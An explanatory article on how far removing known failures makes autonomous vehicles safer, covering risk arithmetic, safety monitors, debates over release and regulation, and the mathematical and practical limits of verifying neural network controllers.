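# Does removing the worst failures make an autonomous system safer? Partial assurance without guarantees

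## What it means to make an autonomous system partly safer

An autonomous system is a machine, such as a self-driving car, delivery robot or drone, that chooses its actions without a person directing each one. In many of these systems, a component trained on data now makes some or all of the decisions. Engineers can rarely prove that such a component will never cause harm, but they can often find and remove the most frequent or most harmful failures. This gives them partial assurance, which is justified confidence that some failures are absent or rare, without a proof that covers them all.

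Removing a failure lowers the total risk if the fix doesn't add a comparable risk or weaken another defence. An assessor learns little from the removal about failures nobody has found yet. Applying this to a real system requires a few terms that safety engineers use more narrowly than most people do.

### Harm, hazard and risk

ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), a guide for people who write safety standards, defines harm as injury or damage to people's health, or damage to property or the environment, and a hazard as a potential source of harm. The textbook chapter *Safety* gives the example of a pavement delivery robot that travels too fast while failing to recognise pedestrians. This is a hazard even if nobody is ever hurt, because the conditions for an accident are in place.

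A failure mode is a recognisable way a system goes wrong, such as passing a stopped school bus. Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles*, describe a robotaxi that ran into the back half of an articulated bus because its tracking system had followed the front half and ignored the rest. The failure mode is the tracking error rather than the single crash, because the error could recur behind any articulated bus until someone corrects it.

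Risk combines how often harm occurs with how bad it is. The usual way to combine them is to multiply, which gives the expected harm, an idea that *Definitions and Terminology* traces to Abraham de Moivre's Royal Society paper of 1711. For a system with several failure modes, the total risk is a sum:

R = f₁s₁ + f₂s₂ + … + fₙsₙ

Here f is how often a failure mode occurs, for example per million trips, and s is the average harm when it does. A gross failure mode is one that contributes a large share of R because it is frequent, severe or both. The long tail is the many failure modes that are each rare but together may account for much of the risk. Residual risk is the risk that remains after engineers have dealt with the known failures, and according to ISO/IEC every product has some.

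A single total such as R does not show who is harmed. San Francisco's fire department reported 74 incidents of robotaxis interfering with its operations, and Koopman and Widen point out that 11 of them occurred around the Tenderloin, a small and disadvantaged district. An assessor therefore also needs the system's safety profile, which lists every failure mode, how often it occurs, how much harm it does and to whom. Two vehicles with the same R can have very different profiles.

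### Controller, monitor and operating conditions

A learned controller is a component, usually a neural network, that learns to choose actions from training data or by trial and error. *A Mapping of Assurance Techniques for Learning Enabled Autonomous Systems* (Ellis, Wigness and Fiondella, 2023) distinguishes two designs. In an end-to-end design, one network turns sensor readings into steering and acceleration. In a modular design, a perception part builds a model of the surroundings and a separate planning part picks the path.

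Designers who do not fully trust the controller can add a safety monitor, a separate component that watches the controller and intervenes when it detects danger. *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors* (Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli, 2022) describes a simulated car whose monitor had its own laser sensor and triggered emergency braking if the controller was about to cause a crash. The monitor in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) instead switches to a safe controller after a push has disturbed the machine, then returns control to the neural network once the machine is stable.

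Coverage is the share of the controller's dangerous errors that the monitor stops from becoming accidents. If the controller alone would have crashed 50 times and the monitor prevents 45 of those crashes, coverage is 90%.

All of these figures hold only for particular conditions. The operational design domain is the set of conditions (places, speeds, weather) for which the designers built the system, and an error rate measured on dry suburban streets may not hold in snow. Traditional safety engineering often relied on a human operator to stay within these limits, as a pilot does by avoiding extreme weather. Koopman and Widen argue that a driverless vehicle must do this itself and respond acceptably when something unforeseen takes it outside its design domain.

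### An invented delivery vehicle

The running example is a hypothetical delivery vehicle, with numbers chosen to keep the arithmetic easy. Its controller makes 100 dangerous errors per million trips, where a dangerous error is one that leads to an accident unless something else prevents it.

| Failure mode | Dangerous errors per million trips | After removing type A |
|---|---|---|
| Type A | 80 | 0 |
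| Type B | 15 | 15 |
| Long tail | 5 | 5 |
| Total | 100 | 20 |

Removing type A cuts dangerous errors by 80%, from 100 to 20 per million trips. For now the vehicle has no safety monitor, so every dangerous error causes an accident. With a monitor, removing type A may reduce accidents by much less than 80%.

The 80% cut in errors is an 80% cut in risk only if errors of every type do the same harm on average. Suppose type A errors scrape parked cars, at 1 unit of harm each, type B errors injure people, at 20 units each, and errors in the tail average 10 units. Total risk before the fix is then 80 × 1 + 15 × 20 + 5 × 10 = 430 units per million trips. Removing type A errors lowers it to 350, a cut of only 19%. Removing type B instead would have cut risk by 70% while eliminating only 15 errors in every 100. From here on, the vehicle example again assumes that every error does equal harm.

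### A failure mode gone, a lower total, a safe system

After the fix, the vehicle's maker might claim that type A errors no longer happen, that the vehicle's total risk is lower, or that the vehicle is safe. Each claim can be true while another is false, so each needs its own evidence.

Even the narrowest claim about partial safety, that a failure mode is gone, is easy to overstate. Luo, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *A Failure-Driven Data Flywheel for Post-Training Vision-Language-Action Models*, retrained several driving models to cope with a pedestrian who steps out from behind another vehicle. They replayed simulated scenes to each model and checked whether its planned path would hit the pedestrian. For one model, ReCogDrive, the share of critical moments with a predicted collision fell from 61% to 23.5% after five rounds of retraining, a large improvement that still did not eliminate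 the failure. A second model, AutoVLA, also improved on this check. But when it drove in simulation, with each decision affecting what it saw next, it hit the pedestrian in 75% of runs, up from 36% before the retraining. Testing only on replayed scenes would have missed this increase. Further training on situations the model had driven itself into reduced the collision rate to 12%.

Showing that a fix lowers the total risk R requires evidence about the failure modes it was not meant to affect, as well as those it was. Industry practice does not always provide this evidence. Under ISO 26262, a safety standard for road vehicles, manufacturers tend to identify hazards, analyse each one and reduce it until no single hazard poses an unreasonable risk. Koopman and Widen observe that the standard does not explicitly require manufacturers to calculate the net risk of the whole vehicle. UL 4600, a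 standard for autonomous vehicles, bases acceptability on overall risk and strongly recommends adding up the risks.

Calling the vehicle safe means comparing its residual risk with a limit. ISO/IEC defines safety as freedom from risk that is not tolerable, which depends on society's current values as well as on engineering. If the limit were 10 accidents per million trips, the delivery vehicle would still be unsafe after an 80% improvement, whereas with a limit of 150 it would have been safe before the improvement. Many people take "safe" to mean protected from all hazards, which ISO/IEC calls a misunderstanding. This absolute reading also appears in law, and *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk* (2025) warns that driving regulation based on it can leave developers in legal uncertainty or, at worst, keep automated vehicles off the road completely.

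### What can cancel the gain

Suppose the fix for type A introduces a new failure mode that causes N dangerous errors per million trips. The total is then 20 + N, so the fix reduces dangerous errors only if N is below 80. The same subtraction applies to real systems. *Aligning Multi-Trajectory Supervision with Policy Optimization for VLA Driving* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) used 658 difficult scenes to compare two ways of training the same driving network. The paper's method succeeded in 93 scenes where the standard one failed, and failed in 20 where the standard one succeeded, a net gain of 73. This was a comparison of two training methods rather than a repair of one finished system, but evaluating a repair also requires counting both the failures it removes and the failures it introduces.

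Excessive caution often creates new risk. Koopman and Widen describe a robotaxi that immobilises itself to avoid a crash in a situation it cannot handle, and then blocks an emergency crew. Luo and colleagues deliberately produced a milder version of this problem in the driving model ReCogDrive. Their normal training material paired each pedestrian scene with an identical one without the pedestrian. When they left out the pedestrian-free scenes, the model's plans were free of collisions at 94% of critical moments, compared with 75% when the scenes were included. But on an empty road, its plans covered only 22% of the distance a reference driver would travel, compared with 67%. The model was braking more or less indiscriminately, which is itself a hazard because other vehicles can run into one that brakes hard. Terrosi and colleagues describe this as a frequent event in road tests of some autonomous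 vehicles.

A change may also weaken another safeguard against accidents while leaving the controller's own record intact. In the experiments in *Keeping Shielded Data-Driven Controllers Safe Under System Evolution via Model Consistency* (2026), a safety monitor relied on assumptions about how quickly the vehicle could stop. When the brakes became weaker or the vehicle heavier, the vehicle collided if the monitor kept its old settings, but the collisions stopped once the researchers updated it. Retraining the controller can cause similar problems, because a monitor that handled the old errors well may be poorly suited to those that remain.

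The fix does not affect failures that nobody has found. Suppose the delivery company had made 100,000 test trips before the fix. It would expect about eight type A errors, one or two type B errors, and half an error from the entire long tail. The chance of seeing no tail errors would be about 60%. Engineers would find type A quickly, remove it, and quite possibly never learn that the tail exists. The tail's 5 errors per million trips made up a twentieth of all errors before the fix and make up a quarter afterwards.

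New risks and weakened defences are harder to check for in a learned controller than in ordinary code. A programmer who repairs code can list the lines that changed, have a colleague review them and retest whatever depends on them. Retraining adjusts numerical weights that many behaviours share, so training on hidden pedestrians can alter how the vehicle drives on an empty road. When Luo and colleagues retrained ReCogDrive without any of its original driving data, its error on the original task rose by 41.3%; when original data made up half of the training mix, the rise was 4.3%. Averages can conceal such changes. Usama and Qadir (2026), in *Where Did the Update Go?*, gave language models narrow updates, each meant to affect a single subject or policy, and found that only about 7–36% of the changed decisions fell inside the intended area. In their medical and legal updates, average accuracy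 outside that area moved by at most 1.3 percentage points, but 7–13% of the decisions there switched between right and wrong. Driving models may behave differently, but Terrosi and colleagues note that machine learning leaves no record of what changed that could directly support verification. Hatherley (2025), in *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making*, uses the term "update opacity" for users' inability to tell how or why an update has altered a system's behaviour. Engineers therefore have to test the retrained vehicle to find out whether the fix for type A disturbed type B or produced errors that the monitor cannot catch.

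## Choosing the claim: guarantee, numerical limit or comparison

Once the maker of the delivery vehicle has removed type A errors, it must decide what to claim about the vehicle as a whole. It might offer a guarantee, a limit on how often accidents happen, a comparison with an older vehicle or a human driver, or an argument that it has done everything reasonable to reduce the risk. The choice determines what finding would prove the maker wrong.

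### Guarantees and numerical limits

A safety guarantee is a proof that a stated harm cannot occur under stated assumptions. Suppose the delivery vehicle never drives faster than 10 metres per second, begins braking within half a second of detecting an obstacle, and then slows by at least 5 metres per second every second. It travels up to 5 metres before braking and up to 10 metres while braking (10² ÷ (2 × 5)), so it stops within 15 metres. If its sensors also detect every stationary obstacle at least 20 metres ahead, it cannot hit one.

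A single collision with a stationary obstacle would refute this guarantee if all the assumptions held at the time. A collision on an icy road might not refute it, because if the vehicle loses only 3 metres per second of speed each second, it needs nearly 22 metres to stop and the proof no longer applies. The maker therefore has to show both that the proof is correct and that its assumptions hold on the streets where the vehicle operates. With a learned controller, the hardest assumption to support is likely to be that the vehicle detects every obstacle.

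An upper limit on accident frequency allows for some accidents. The maker might claim, with 95% confidence, that the vehicle causes fewer than 25 accidents per million trips. The 95% means that if the true rate were 25 or more, testing would produce a record good enough to support the claim at most 5% of the time. It takes more than one accident to refute such a claim. If the maker had claimed a limit of 10 and the vehicle then had 20 accidents in a million trips, the claim would be very hard to defend, because a vehicle with a true rate of 10 would have 20 or more accidents in only about one in 300 sets of a million trips.

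Low limits take a great deal of driving to support, as discussed in "Testing for rare failures". The arithmetic also assumes that accidents are independent. Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety*, point out that this may not hold when vehicles run the same software, because a faulty update or a power cut that disables traffic lights could affect hundreds of vehicles at once.

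### Comparisons with an older system or a human driver

A developer who has just fixed a failure often claims only that the new version is no worse than the old one. Evidence that the new version does more harm in the same conditions would refute that claim. Even if the claim is true, both versions could be unacceptably dangerous. "Using earlier safe operation as evidence after a fix" covers the mathematics.

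Railway engineers use a broader comparison known as "globally at least equivalent". A new system must be at least as safe overall as the comparable system already in service, but it may be worse in one respect if it makes up for this elsewhere.

Automated driving is usually compared with human driving. In 2017 an ethics commission set up by Germany's transport ministry concluded that authorities should license automated systems only if they are expected to cause less harm than human driving, "a positive balance of risks". If a system met that condition, the commission accepted residual risks that were technically unavoidable. According to Koopman and Widen, positive risk balance has since become the German car industry's main guide to acceptable safety. They define it a little more loosely, as being no less safe than a human driver and ideally safer.

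The result of the comparison depends heavily on which human drivers the developer chooses. A new robotaxi on quiet city streets in good weather has an easier task than the average American driver, whose car is about 12 years old and who sometimes drives in snow or on dangerous rural roads. The average also includes drunk drivers. In Pennsylvania, the fatality rate per mile on the most dangerous type of road is about five times the rate on the safest. Koopman and Widen cite a survey by Liu and colleagues which suggested that people might tolerate automated vehicles four to five times as safe as human drivers. A careless choice of roads could produce a difference that large without any improvement in driving.

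Differences in equipment can make a comparison misleading in the same way. Suppose older cars have 100 crashes over a given distance, and new cars with automatic emergency braking have 80 over the same distance when people drive them. Switching on the automated driver raises the new cars' figure to 90. The developer can truthfully report 10% fewer crashes than the older cars, even though the automated driver has increased the new cars' crashes by 12.5%. Koopman and Widen call this a risk subsidy. They cite an analysis by Goodall (2023) in which early adopters of one driver-assistance feature had an adjusted crash rate 11% higher with the feature on than with it off.

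Total harm can increase even when a fair comparison shows less harm per mile. Koopman notes in *How Safe Is Really “Safe Enough” for Autonomous Vehicles?* that cheap automated travel could put more traffic on the roads. If injuries per mile fell by 20% while mileage rose by 30%, total injuries would rise by 4%.

### Claims about what the developer has done

In Britain, the usual legal test is whether a risk is as low as reasonably practicable, or ALARP. To refute an ALARP claim, an inspector must identify a worthwhile safety measure that the developer could have taken at reasonable cost but did not. Type B errors now make up three-quarters of the delivery vehicle's dangerous errors. If another month's work would remove them, leaving them in place would undermine the claim, even if the vehicle already had fewer accidents than human drivers.

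In the United States and the European Union, the prevailing test is the absence of unreasonable risk. American regulators weigh the product's usefulness, people's exposure to the risk, the severity and likelihood of harm, and whether a feasible alternative design would avoid it. Koopman and Widen observe that in practice these regulators apply the test to individual features, mainly through recalls, so a claim to meet it is usually refuted by a specific defect.

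A car with the worst crash rate on the road can still pass if nobody can trace its crashes to a particular fault. Koopman imagines a city in which every car drives as well as an average 18-year-old. There might be nothing to recall, yet the roads could be more dangerous than before, because most drivers today are older and safer. Comparing total harm would expose this problem, but it could miss an easily fixed defect in an otherwise excellent fleet.

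### Does a lower total justify release?

Koopman and Widen trace the popular case for early release to a 2017 report by Kalra and Groves of the RAND Corporation, a research institute. On their reading, the argument is that self-driving vehicles should go on the road even if they are only 10% safer than human drivers, because people die while developers wait for something better. A more radical argument is that extra deaths now are acceptable if early release speeds up a technology that will save more people later. Koopman and Widen object that releasing vehicles on that basis exposes today's road users to danger for a benefit that may never arrive.

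They agree that automated vehicles should do no more harm in total than human drivers, but do not think this is enough. Their main objections concern who gets hurt, how the vehicle was driving, and whether the developer could have prevented the harm.

To show how risk can move from one group to another, Koopman and Widen imagine total deaths falling by half while every remaining victim is a child getting on or off a school bus. In a later version by Koopman, automation cuts American road deaths from about 40,000 a year to 10,000, but all 10,000 victims are children on marked crossings near schools, hit by vehicles speeding through red lights. Koopman doubts that the public would consider this a success, and thinks it would be right not to.

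The children's deaths in that example also involve driving that would be a crime if a person did it. Courts judge drivers on the case before them, so 40 years without an accident does not excuse someone who runs a red light while drunk and causes a crash. Koopman and Widen argue that a halved fatality rate should not excuse a computer driver either. They would also count crashes in which the other driver was at fault. Robotaxis that brake unexpectedly could be hit from behind twice as often as human drivers without being at fault.

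The remaining objection is that a good average safety record does not justify leaving a defect that the developer could fix at reasonable cost. If vehicles repeatedly crash at emergency scenes, for example, Koopman and Widen expect the public to demand a fix before anyone knows whether human drivers do better there.

### An example where injuries halve but pedestrians fare worse

Suppose human drivers in a city injure 1,000 people a year. Replacing them with automated vehicles would halve the total but raise pedestrian injuries from 100 to 150. Sixty of those 150 injuries would come from one failure mode, in which a turning vehicle does not give way to people crossing a side street. Engineers could fix this in six months.

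| Injuries per year | Human drivers | Automated, before the fix | Automated, after the fix | Restricted release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle occupants | 800 | 280 | 280 | 436 |
| Cyclists | 100 | 70 | 70 | 79 |
| Pedestrians | 100 | 150 | 90 | 93 |
| Total | 1,000 | 500 | 440 | 608 |

The maker could truthfully claim a positive risk balance today. But if the fix is affordable, it could not claim to have reduced the risk as far as reasonably practicable, and a regulator could well treat the failure to give way as an unreasonable risk.

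Waiting six months for the fix would mean 500 injuries, compared with 250 if the vehicles were already on the road. The delay would spare 25 pedestrians, but another 260 vehicle occupants and 15 cyclists would be hurt. These additional injuries are the strongest reply to Koopman and Widen. The people injured during a delay are as real as the pedestrians, although nobody can name them in advance and newspapers won't connect their injuries to the decision to wait. In Koopman's example, keeping human drivers would mean 30,000 more deaths every year.

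Koopman rejects settling the matter by weighting victims differently, because a single score lets one group's safety concerns override another's. Koopman instead proposes that a vehicle meet every item on a list of minimum requirements, including no substantial increase in risk for any identifiable group of road users. But refusing release still implies a weighting. Here, the injury counts justify refusal only if one pedestrian injury counts for at least 11 injuries to occupants and cyclists (275 ÷ 25).

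A rule that no group may be worse off also treats today's distribution of injuries as a baseline worth protecting, although nobody designed that distribution to be fair. The rule becomes harder to satisfy as an assessor divides people into more groups. If the assessor checks 20 groups whose risk has not changed, using independent tests that each have a 5% chance of a false alarm, at least one group will appear worse off about 64% of the time. Limiting the rule to "substantial" increases in risk helps, but someone still has to decide what is substantial.

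The objection about negligent driving is a stronger argument about liability than about release. A court can make the manufacturer pay for a crash at a red light while the rest of the fleet keeps running, and Koopman and Widen propose holding manufacturers responsible in such cases. Much of Koopman's argument also concerns what the public will accept rather than what would do the least harm, though the two are connected because a public backlash could stop a programme that would have prevented many injuries.

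The argument against delay depends on the developer already knowing that the vehicle is safer, but Koopman writes that no company yet has enough data for a statistically credible conclusion about fatality rates, and any software update can change the rate. If the 500 in the table were only a forecast and the true figure might be 1,100, waiting would no longer be certain to do harm. Injuries and minor crashes are more common than deaths, so evidence about them arrives sooner, but a good record on minor crashes does not prove a low death rate.

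The regulator may also have an option between full release and none. Suppose the maker keeps its vehicles away from the junctions where the failure occurs, so that they do 70% of the city's driving and people do the rest. Suppose also that injuries are spread evenly across the distance driven. The last column of the table shows that there would then be 608 injuries a year, with every group better off than under human drivers. Over the six months, this restricted release would prevent 196 of the 250 injuries that full release would prevent. It would meet the demands for a lower total and for no group to lose out, but with 54 more injuries than full release. This option is available only because engineers know where the failure happens. If it could happen anywhere, the regulator would have to choose between full release and none.

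### What current rules require

On 24 June 2026 the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, a United Nations body, approved the same technical rules for automated driving under two treaties. The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026) reports that more than half of the 62 parties to a 1958 agreement voted on the rules, all in favour. Under that agreement, countries that apply the regulation recognise one another's vehicle approvals. The United States, China and Canada were among 13 countries that approved the rules under a 1998 agreement, which lets each country decide whether and how to put them into national law.

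The regulation under the 1958 agreement is not yet in force. A notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, gives governments six months to object. Unless more than a fifth of them do, the regulation takes effect at the end of January 2027.

The UN rules combine a comparison with a test of unreasonable risk. According to *UN automated driving regulation*, a commentary by the law firm Shoosmiths, an automated driving system must be at least as safe as a "competent and careful human driver" and must not create unreasonable risk for occupants or other road users. A competent and careful driver is a more demanding standard than the average of all drivers, because that average includes drunk drivers. The reference to other road users gives an assessor grounds to object if a vehicle protects its passengers at the expense of pedestrians.

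However, nobody keeps crash statistics for competent and careful drivers as a group, so manufacturers must construct the comparison themselves. In May 2026 Britain proposed a clarification to the official guidance (GlobalAutoRegs, *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, 2026). It would ask manufacturers to explain how they apply the concept of a competent and careful driver, and let them either compare the system with a reference driver or assess its behaviour. A related proposal listed by GlobalAutoRegs adds that no single approach is presumed better. Two manufacturers could therefore make the same claim using different tests, and a finding that refuted one manufacturer's claim might not refute the other's.

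Manufacturers must support the claim with a safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence. According to Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026), authorities will review this argument instead of relying on a fixed set of tests, and manufacturers must keep monitoring their vehicles after release. The EU's 2022 regulation already takes a similar approach. In *A Laboratory on the Road*, Eriksson (2026) argues that approval under that regulation never resolves the uncertainty about how the vehicles will behave. Regulators and manufacturers keep adjusting the rules and the technology after release, which in Eriksson's view makes the public the subjects of a continuing experiment. On that reading, approval means the safety claim is good enough to act on for now, but later evidence from the road can overturn it.

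Britain also uses a careful and competent human driver as its benchmark. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to write safety principles that aim for at least that level of safety, and for automated vehicles to improve road safety across Great Britain. The draft Statement of Safety Principles includes obeying traffic rules, responding to hazards, behaving predictably and protecting vulnerable road users. ITS UK's *Response to the Consultation on Automated Vehicles* (2026), from a transport technology industry group, supports the draft but asks for clear definitions, objective metrics and practical evidence requirements. Without them, it would be hard to say what evidence could show that a vehicle does not behave "predictably".

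As of May 2026, the United States had no federal safety rule in force specifically for automated driving systems. Manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet general safety standards, and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) can seek a recall if a defect emerges. In January, NHTSA requested comments on the draft UN rules and how they might relate to future American ones (*Notice and Request for Comment*, 2026).

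The agency appears to be planning pass-or-fail tests. Its head, Jonathan Morrison, said in July that it would seek public comment to identify "behavioral competencies" for automated vehicles and tests to measure them. Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026) reports that Morrison wants manufacturers to "know with certainty" whether a vehicle complies, and aims to finish the rules before President Trump's term ends. The agency is also proposing to drop requirements written for human drivers, such as a brake pedal in vehicles that no person will drive.

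Tests of this kind suit a developer who has removed a glaring type of failure. If vehicles have been passing stopped school buses, a school-bus test gives the developer a clear target and the regulator a clear way to detect a failed fix. But a vehicle could pass every test on the list and still injure more people than human drivers do, through failures that nobody thought to test for.

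## Finding out what can be proved about a learned controller

Passing a school-bus test shows only that a vehicle behaved well during the test. A proof can cover every situation in a stated set, including ones nobody thought to try. Researchers can now produce such proofs for many small neural networks and for some simple machines controlled by a network. Proofs about a vehicle in traffic are much harder, partly for mathematical reasons and partly because a proof describes a simplified vehicle on a simplified street.

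### Bounding a network's output

A proof begins with a property, which is a precise statement about inputs and outputs. The stopping-distance guarantee for the delivery vehicle assumed that the vehicle never drives faster than 10 metres per second. If a neural network sets the speed, the property to prove is that no input makes the network output a speed above 10 metres per second.

Suppose the network has one input, x, the clear distance ahead in metres, which ranges from 0 to 20. It has two neurons of a very common type, the rectified linear unit or ReLU, which outputs its input if that is positive and zero otherwise:

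h₁ = max(0, x)

h₂ = max(0, x − 8)

speed = h₁ − h₂

Up to 8 metres, h₂ is zero and the speed equals the distance. Beyond 8 metres, the speed is x − (x − 8), which is always 8. The property is therefore true, with 2 metres per second to spare.

Nobody can read a network of thousands of neurons this way, so engineers use a program called a verifier. The simplest automatic method, interval bound propagation, carries the lowest and highest possible values through the network layer by layer. With x between 0 and 20, h₁ lies between 0 and 20, and h₂ lies between 0 and 12. These bounds allow a top speed of 20 metres per second, which is the highest h₁ minus the lowest h₂. The verifier cannot confirm the limit of 10, so it raises an alarm.

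The alarm is false. h₁ reaches 20 only when the obstacle is 20 metres away, and h₂ is zero only when the obstacle is within 8 metres. The method treats the two neurons as independent, although both depend on the same distance. Dividing the distances into slices 2 metres wide makes the bounds tight enough:

| Distance ahead (m) | h₁ | h₂ | Bounds on speed (m/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 20 (undivided) | 0 to 20 | 0 to 12 | −12 to 20 |
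| 6 to 8 | 6 to 8 | 0 | 6 to 8 |
| 8 to 10 | 8 to 10 | 0 to 2 | 6 to 10 |
| 18 to 20 | 18 to 20 | 10 to 12 | 6 to 10 |

Ten slices cover the whole range and none allows a speed above 10, which proves the property.

Slicing requires many more checks as the number of inputs grows. With ten slices per input, one input needs 10 checks and five inputs need 100,000. A photo of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 colour values, which would need more checks than any computer could perform. Better methods record how each neuron depends on the inputs, so that terms such as x and −x cancel, and split the problem only where the bounds are still too loose. The best tools at the field's annual contest work this way, according to *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026).

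A sound method may overestimate the range of a network's outputs but never underestimates it, so any property it proves is true, though it may fail to prove some true properties. A verifier therefore ends with a proof, a counterexample (an input that violates the property) or no answer.

### Following the vehicle through time

Whether a speed is safe depends on where it takes the vehicle. Engineers therefore combine the network with a model of the vehicle and its surroundings. They call this combination a closed loop because each action changes the network's next input. They then compute the reachable set, which contains every state the system could enter from the given starting states.

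Suppose the delivery vehicle adopts each new speed at once and the network updates it every tenth of a second. The next distance is then x − 0.1 × speed. A vehicle that starts 18 to 20 metres from a stationary obstacle travels at 8 metres per second, so after eight updates it is 11.6 to 13.6 metres away.

Interval bounds give a much wider range. They put the first speed between 6 and 10, so the next distance lies between 17 and 19.4 metres. The verifier feeds this range back into the network, and the range grows by a fifth at every step. After eight steps it runs from 8.3 to 16.9 metres. If the property required the vehicle to be at least 10 metres away then, the verifier would raise another false alarm.

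*ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes a yearly exercise in which tools try to verify closed-loop systems. In one problem, a spacecraft approaching another must keep below a speed limit that depends on its distance. Simulated runs looked stable, but the reachable set computed by one tool, CORA, grew until it was useless. Another tool, JuliaReach, produced a proof only after the range of starting speeds was halved.

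Engineers can sometimes avoid this growth by finding a set of safe states that the vehicle can never leave. For the delivery vehicle, this set can be all distances greater than zero. If the obstacle is within 8 metres, the next distance is x − 0.1x, or 0.9x. If it is further away, the next distance is x − 0.8, which is more than 7. The distance stays above zero in both cases, so checking a single step proves that the vehicle never hits the obstacle. Rueß and Burton (2022), in *Safe AI*, define automatic emergency braking as safe if braking from any state in the safe set leads to another state in that set. With many variables, finding a suitable set can be the hardest part of the proof.

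### Limits set by mathematics

Guy Katz and colleagues showed in *Reluplex* (2017) that verifying such properties is NP-complete for ReLU networks. Solutions to an NP-complete problem are easy to check, but nobody knows a method that finds them quickly in every case. A fast method for one NP-complete problem would give fast methods for all of them, and most computer scientists doubt that any exists.

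A benchmark in the verification competition shows why verification is difficult by turning logic puzzles into neural networks. A puzzle consists of clauses such as "A or B or not C", and a solution makes every clause true. With 1 for true and 0 for false, a neuron that computes max(0, c − a − b) outputs 1 when this clause is false and 0 when it is true. The benchmark uses one neuron per clause, plus two per variable to reject inputs that are not exactly 0 or 1. The network can produce a forbidden output only if the puzzle has a solution. A verifier that was fast on every network could therefore quickly decide whether any such puzzle has a solution, which is an NP-complete problem.

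This result concerns the worst case, so it does not rule out quick proofs for particular networks. Katz and colleagues tested their method on ACAS Xu, a set of 45 networks that advise aircraft which way to turn to avoid a collision. One property requires that a network never report "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching. Each network has only 300 neurons, but each neuron can be on or off. That gives up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations, or about 10⁹⁰, so a verifier has to rule out huge groups of them at once. The original checks took from seconds to days, and some never finished. In the 2026 competition, organisers allowed 116 seconds for each of the 186 ACAS Xu checks.

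The limit for closed loops is stricter. A hybrid system mixes continuous motion with sudden switches, as when a car changes from cruising to braking. Thomas Henzinger and colleagues showed in 1995 that reachability is undecidable even for fairly simple classes of hybrid system, which means that no algorithm can always determine whether such a system will reach a given state. A hybrid system can imitate a computer, for example by storing a count in a continuous variable and halving that variable to add one. An algorithm that could determine reachability for every hybrid system could therefore also determine whether any computer program eventually stops, which Alan Turing proved impossible in 1936.

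Faster computers could make more NP-complete checks practical, but an undecidable problem would remain undecidable. Undecidability rules out only a single method that works for every system, so the proof that the delivery vehicle never reaches the obstacle still holds. Verification tools usually cover a fixed period, such as five seconds, and compute a set somewhat larger than the true reachable set. Because this set is larger, they sometimes return no answer.

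### Gaps between the proof and the street

The remaining obstacles are practical. They can make a correct proof irrelevant, and a better algorithm may not help.

#### Nobody can define a pedestrian in pixels

The rule "never exceed 10 metres per second" translates directly into numbers, but translating "brake for every pedestrian" would require a formula that separates all images containing a pedestrian from all images without one. Nobody has such a formula, and if one existed, the vehicle could use it as a perfect pedestrian detector and would not need a learned one.

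Rueß and Burton use the term "semantic gap" for a mismatch between what designers intend and what they specify. In *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems* (2023), Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues doubt that learned components can match the reliability of the best conventional software, partly because specifications are lacking.

Researchers usually prove something narrower, called local robustness. They take one image with a known label and prove that the network gives that label as long as no pixel changes by more than a small amount. The proof does not extend to other images, such as one of a pedestrian in an unfamiliar costume. The changes can also be tiny, as in one competition benchmark for indoor robots, where the camera moves by about a hundredth of a millimetre.

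Another benchmark uses a second network to generate pictures of a vehicle at a chosen distance, with four more numbers to vary the surroundings. The verifier checks whether the estimated distance is correct for every picture generated from a given range of these inputs. This makes the property exact, but the proof covers only pictures the network can generate. If it cannot generate glare from a wet road, for example, the proof does not cover real camera images with that glare.

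#### The model of the world may be wrong

A closed-loop proof is about equations, and small differences in them can reverse the result. In one problem that Sasaki and colleagues describe, a network has to swing a pendulum into a range of angles within half a second and keep it there. Three tools modelled the network as updating its command 20 times a second and holding it steady in between, and all three proved that it succeeds. A fourth tool, immrax, can only model a network that responds continuously, and under that assumption the same network fails. Both results are correct for the system each tool modelled, so an engineer has to find out which model matches the machine.

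A model that is accurate at release can also become inaccurate later. In the experiments with weakened brakes and heavier vehicles described earlier, collisions began when the vehicles no longer matched the monitor's assumptions.

Streets are harder to model than pendulums because they contain people and because situations that designers did not foresee keep arising. Suppose a proof rules out every dangerous error by the delivery vehicle when the proof's assumptions hold, and they hold on 99.9% of trips. The proof does not cover the other 1,000 trips in every million, so by itself it can only support a claim that errors occur on at most 1,000 trips per million, although the vehicle actually makes about 20 errors per million trips. To support a limit of 20, engineers would have to show that the assumptions fail on at most 20 trips per million. That requires statistical evidence, which "Testing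 for rare failures" covers.

#### The vehicle's computer may calculate differently

Mathematical proofs usually use exact numbers, but computers round them. In common 32-bit arithmetic, adding 1 to 100 million and then subtracting 100 million gives 0, because the 1 is lost in rounding. Doing the subtraction first gives 1. Different chips may add the same numbers in different orders, so the same network can produce slightly different outputs on each.

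In *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) found that some counterexamples violated a property on one machine and satisfied it on another. They scored the tools twice, first accepting only exact violations and then allowing a tolerance of one millionth. The tolerance raised the number of answers marked wrong from 2 to 20 for CORA and from 0 to 19 for NNV.

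For 2026 the organisers required the input of every counterexample to meet the specification exactly, and reran each one in a fixed software environment. This made the scores reproducible, but the environment rounds its numbers, so rerunning a counterexample there cannot settle cases very close to the limit. The problem is larger when a developer compresses a network to lower-precision numbers to fit a vehicle's computer. The safest course is to verify the compressed version, include rounding in the bounds and leave a margin, like the 2 metres per second in the speed example.

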